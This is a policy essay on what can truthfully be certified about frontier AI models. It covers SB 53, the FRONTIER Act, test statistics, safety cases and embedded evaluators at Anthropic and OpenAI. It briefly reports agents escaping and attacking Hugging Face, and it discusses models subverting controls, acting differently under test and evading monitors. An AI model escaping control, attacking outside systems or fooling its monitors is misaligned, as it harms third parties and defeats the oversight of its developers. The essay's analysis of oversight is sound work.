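Anthropic and OpenAI have both published frameworks to comply with SB 53. OpenAI's covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, where the Midas Project and others previously had few commitments to hold it to. The EU code probably deserves some of the credit, since OpenAI wrote its framework to comply with both. The Midas Project could also check the documents, much as Thomas Cox could ask about the affidavits at GMAC.

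There is much less evidence that the law has made models safer. OpenAI's new precautions are the best-documented change in practice, but the attack on Hugging Face is a more likely cause than the threat of a fine of up to $1 million. The law had been in force for six months when the agents escaped. The law may still have prevented other failures that nobody heard about.

From January 2027, California's emergency-services office must publish annual figures on critical safety incidents, but these will help researchers only a little because they will be anonymous and combined. Researchers will not be able to see whether developers with stricter frameworks had fewer incidents. If the number rises, they also will not know whether models became more dangerous or developers became better at noticing problems.

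The effect on promises should be easier to measure, because the frameworks are public. Researchers could remove the names and dates, then ask people to count the commitments in each version that an outsider could check. A drop in the count after January 2026 would suggest that the law had encouraged vagueness, although competition could have the same effect. Comparing Anthropic's binding framework with its voluntary policy from the same month would be more informative, since Anthropic would have been under the same competitive pressure when it wrote both. If the voluntary policy contained many more checkable commitments, the most likely reason would be that breaking them carries less legal risk.

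A voluntary policy can still create legal risk, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. If a company says it follows its voluntary policy and does not, the Attorney General could argue that it has made such a statement. The company can avoid this risk by saying that it has changed or dropped the policy, so the ban does more to keep companies honest about their safeguards than to preserve the safeguards themselves.

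Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly". That is a low standard, but some companies may still have failed to meet it. Whether they did will remain uncertain until the Attorney General brings a case under SB 53 or explains why he has not.

SB 1047 would have partly remedied vague promises by requiring developers to state their rules "in an objective manner", with enough detail for an outsider to tell whether they had followed them. A developer could still have chosen weak rules, but it would have had more trouble calling them ambiguous afterwards. Gallagher goes further and wants an independent body to write the standards, as one does for company accounts, because a company can pass an audit against empty promises. By contrast, the policy writer Dean Ball has argued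 that AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility is a strength. His argument is more convincing against rules about which tests to run than against a requirement that developers state clearly which tests they have promised.

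## What can truthfully be certified about a frontier model, and by whom

A developer that ran a test it had promised to run can truthfully certify that it did, and an outsider with access to the records can check. It is harder to certify that the test was good enough, and harder still to certify that the model is safe. A statement such as "we evaluated the model and it is safe to release" combines these claims, although each needs different evidence.

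### Procedures, results and safety

| Statement | Evidence it needs | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran this test on the final version before release" | Dated records that identify the test and the version | An auditor who can see the records, even without much AI expertise |
| "The model failed none of the 1,000 tests" | The model's outputs, the settings and the scoring rules | Someone who can rerun the tests on the same version |
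| "The model is acceptably safe for this use" | An argument that connects the tests and safeguards to the way people will use the model, and a decision about how much risk to accept | Experts can look for gaps in the argument, but the acceptable level of risk is a question for governments and the public |

An engineer who ran a test can vouch for the procedure from her own knowledge. This assurance has some value, but a company can run a test on schedule and document it fully even if the test is useless.

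In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR (2026) warned that the result depended heavily on how it scored the tasks, so anyone who certifies a score should include the scoring rules. METR was also under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the test.

A claim of acceptable safety includes a value judgement that no test can settle. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would have outside organisations assess whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, defined as one that a model's expected benefits outweigh. Two honest assessors could agree about every test and still reach opposite conclusions because one expects the model to cure more diseases. An assessor can truthfully certify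 that she holds an opinion on whether the risk is acceptable, and what she based it on.

### What 1,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests that represent real use, and the model fails none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. For n tests with no failures, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

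At ten million uses a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 tests are too few to show that. To certify at most one failure a day with the same confidence, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

The bound also assumes that the developer didn't keep testing new versions until one passed. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If the developer tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes. A certificate should therefore include the number of versions tested and the result for the one released.

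The other assumptions are doubtful for AI. Tests miss some of the things people do with a model. If a model is used 10 million times a day, 1% of those uses are of a kind that nobody tested, and the model fails in a tenth of that 1%, it will fail 10,000 times a day without having failed a single test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on what it had learned.

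Tests are often not independent either. If the 1,000 tests are 20 tasks with 50 rewordings each, and the model handles every rewording of a task the same way, the developer has only 20 independent results, and the upper bound is about 14%.

Models also change after testing, as developers update them and customers connect them to new tools. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use.

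A developer could try to make up for these gaps by monitoring the model after release. With ten million uses a day, even a rare failure will soon appear, provided the monitor recognises it. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2026 that models are becoming harder to monitor.

A statement that "our monitors would catch this" can become false when the developer releases a new model, even if the monitors stay the same. The statement needs an expiry date and the number of planted failures the monitors caught in a recent trial.

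This arithmetic helps little with catastrophes. Even one failure that kills thousands of people would be too many, and nobody can run millions of realistic trials to measure how likely that is. A developer that claims such a risk is low therefore has to support the claim with argument.

### Signing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the aftermath of the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster. A safety case starts from a main claim, such as that a coding agent will not seriously damage its customers' systems, and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. These might be that the agent lacks the ability to do serious damage, that safeguards would stop it, or that staff would notice in time to undo the harm.

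OpenAI has asked Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies whether models act against their developers' intentions, to assess four claims that would fit into such an argument. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them: training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, no model has attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. An assessor can rerun tests for the second claim and search logs for the third. The fourth is a prediction, and a new model could make it false.

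A signed safety case is more useful than a signed conclusion because it shows what the conclusion depends on. If the case assumes that the agent has no internet access and a customer later connects it, readers can see that the argument no longer applies.

The main objection is that safety cases can become advocacy. The people who write them know the conclusion they need, so they look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official *Nimrod Review* (2009), led by Charles Haddon-Cave, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. People working on the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for so long.

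Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and easier to understand. Defenders of safety cases can point out that a company that releases a model already believes, or at least implies, that it is safe. Writing down the reasons gives other people a chance to find mistakes in them. A regulator could require the author to list the evidence against her conclusion and the findings that would change her mind.

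Another reply is to have outsiders look for flaws in the argument, and some evidence suggests this works for AI. Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases, and METR has reviewed several. METR (2026) found that part of the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

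According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research appeared to have "already been crossed". Well-informed people can evidently disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold that the company itself set.

These reviews show that an outsider will object to a weak argument. They don't show what happens when an objection would have serious consequences, because METR agreed with the August report that the risk was low. An independent reviewer is also not enough by itself. The Nimrod safety case had one, who approved it without checking it properly.

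### Who would do the checking

Illinois, unlike California, requires annual outside audits under SB 315, which became law in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act would create two federal checks: an annual audit for large developers, and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier for the very largest. Anthropic and OpenAI have invited evaluators to work inside their offices. The table compares the two proposed federal checks with these voluntary arrangements.

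| | Annual auditor (FRONTIER Act) | Licensed verifier (FRONTIER Act) | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | Presumably the developer | METR takes no payment, but Anthropic supplies free computing | Transluce, one of the four, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing |
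| What they see | Whatever is reasonably necessary | Whatever is reasonably necessary, at any time | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Selected models and records |
| Who can redact | The developer, with a published reason | The government gets the report when the developer does | Anthropic, within set categories | OpenAI can request redactions |
| If they object | The objection goes into a published report | They must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary | METR can publish the objection | They can publish it, subject to redactions; Transluce can also go to a board committee |

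### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would check each year whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety framework. The lead auditor would sign the results, which would mostly be about procedures. Such an audit is only as demanding as the framework, but the bill would also have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks.

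The auditor could see unredacted documents, but the developer could stop her from taking notes or removing copies. Without notes or copies, she would find it harder to defend her findings later or show them to a colleague. The bill is also unclear about what the government would see. One clause has the developer send officials a redacted copy of the audit report, while another has it send them an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication.

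The licensed verifier has a harder job, because it must judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need one, so verifiers would probably have only a handful of customers and depend heavily on each. Gujarat's pollution auditors had a similar reason to please their clients until the experiment assigned them to plants at random. The bill would instead require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and have Congress's audit office report every year on whether they are. The report could reveal that verifiers had become too lenient, but they would still depend on the same few customers.

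The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. This rewards verifiers for reporting problems, but also for attaching a long list of recommendations to every report, much as American auditors began to issue more false warnings of bankruptcy.

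The bill gives a verifier's objection more force than any of the voluntary arrangements. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. For less urgent problems, the verifier could recommend changes and report them to the government.

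The bill would also stop states from imposing their own auditing requirements on developers, a clause aimed partly at SB 315. If Congress passes it soon, Illinois's audits may end before anyone can learn much from them.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company laptops and desks, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, although Anthropic chose METR and a bank can't choose its examiners.

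Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR says on its website that it is funded by donations and that companies give it access and free use of their models. This removes the pressure that a fee would create, but METR can't do this work without access, so it still has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies that provide it.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can require redactions in categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic decides what falls within these categories.

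METR's first large report from inside Anthropic was published under broader redaction terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. The evaluators had begun work in August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so the agreement probably predated the narrower redaction categories announced in October.

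METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But the public can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions and has to take it on trust, though METR's reputation makes that more reasonable than trusting the company alone. A regulator with the unredacted report could check the reasoning, which is an argument for giving regulators that version.

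### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected records, which it calls "not comparable" to employee-level access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people worked at OpenAI for four months.

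OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff and decides whether to give them anything beyond the agreed access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on experimental models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will at least receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

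Assessors' contact with employees is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a project may not want her employer to know she is talking to an assessor. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

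Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has its own attestation requirement. Apollo can publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. This could improve accuracy, because an engineer may misremember something that the company can look up. It also lets OpenAI keep an awkward remark out of the report by refusing to attest to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

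Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. It will analyse the insides of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but an assessor that a developer might buy has a different conflict of interest from one that takes a fee.

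Both companies choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to propose by mid-December how governments could help fund such evaluators and protect their independence. If a government also chose the evaluators, the arrangement would be much more like the one that worked in Gujarat.

### Two certificates for the same deployment

Suppose a developer is about to release version 4.2 of a coding agent that can change files on its customers' computers. A law could ask an executive to sign this:

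> Appropriate safeguards are in place.

Or it could ask for something like this:

> I have read the test records for version 4.2. It completed 1,000 tasks that we drew at random from last month's customer requests, using the tools customers will have. It changed no files without permission. Three earlier versions changed files without permission in two, five and one of the same tasks. We have not tested tasks longer than four hours, and the agent stops at that limit. This certificate expires in 90 days, or when we change the model or its tools.

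An executive could sign the vague certificate after asking the head of engineering whether the safeguards were all right. If she signs it every month, she will probably stop asking. To sign the detailed one honestly, she has to open the records, match the version number and find out how her staff chose the tasks. She may also discover that nobody has checked whether the agent stops after four hours.

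The certificates also differ in what the signer is liable for. To show that the vague one was false, a prosecutor would have to prove what "appropriate" meant, and OpenAI's dispute over the words "in conjunction with" suggests how long that argument could last. But after a disaster, a jury may decide with hindsight that the safeguards were obviously inappropriate, and a vague certificate would leave even a careful executive with little in writing to defend herself.

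The detailed certificate makes the executive answerable for facts. It is false if the records show that the agent was tested on 940 tasks instead of 1,000, or that it deleted a folder. If the agent later destroys a customer's files through a failure too rare to appear in 1,000 tests, the certificate was still true and the executive has not lied, though the customer may be able to claim compensation from the company.

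An auditor could check the detailed certificate without rerunning every task. If the developer had concealed failures in 50 of the 1,000 tasks, an auditor who reran 50 tasks at random would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the failures, assuming they recurred. No comparable test exists for whether safeguards are "appropriate".

A developer can truthfully sign a detailed certificate for a dangerous model by choosing easy tests. Because the certificate describes the tests, an expert can object, for example, that testing an agent on 1,000 ordinary requests doesn't show what happens when a criminal uses it. Someone other than the signer still has to decide which tests are enough. A regulator or outside verifier, who can give reasons for the decision, is better suited to make it than an executive who has a release date to meet.

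### The case against making one person sign

Opponents of personal certification can point out that no one person knows whether a frontier model is safe, since hundreds of people may have worked on it. A company might also give the job of signing to a head of safety who cannot delay the release. If something goes wrong, the company can dismiss her and carry on, as mortgage companies could with the employees who signed their foreclosure affidavits.

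A law could reduce this danger by splitting the certificate in two. The engineer who ran the tests would certify what she did and found, and the executive who decides on the release would certify that she had read the results and chosen to go ahead. Each would vouch only for something she knew or controlled, and the company would remain liable for both statements. The executive might still blame the engineer, but she would have signed a statement that she had read the engineer's results.

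Personal liability gives a company's lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording. Legislators can limit this by requiring the form to state the model version, the tests, the number of runs and failures, and the important uses that nobody tested.

The most worrying objection is that certification could make testing less candid. If a bad result might later contradict a signed certification, the signatory's staff have a reason not to run the test, or to discuss their concerns without writing them down. METR has acknowledged that requiring developers to disclose risks could encourage them to avoid discovering any, according to PulseAugur's summary of one of METR's proposals. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens at AI developers, and doing so would be hard because the evidence would be tests that nobody ran.

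The wording of the law can strengthen or weaken the incentive to avoid looking for problems. If it punishes only false claims of safety, the easiest way to stay honest is not to look. If it requires certain tests whatever the result, and accepts "the model failed 12 times and we are releasing it for these reasons" as a valid certificate, a bad result puts the signer in no legal danger so long as she reports it. The company may still dislike publishing the 12 failures, so some staff will feel pressure to choose gentler tests. Outside evaluators who can choose and run their own tests are a partial remedy. METR will have some of that freedom at OpenAI, where it will study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities in studying it.
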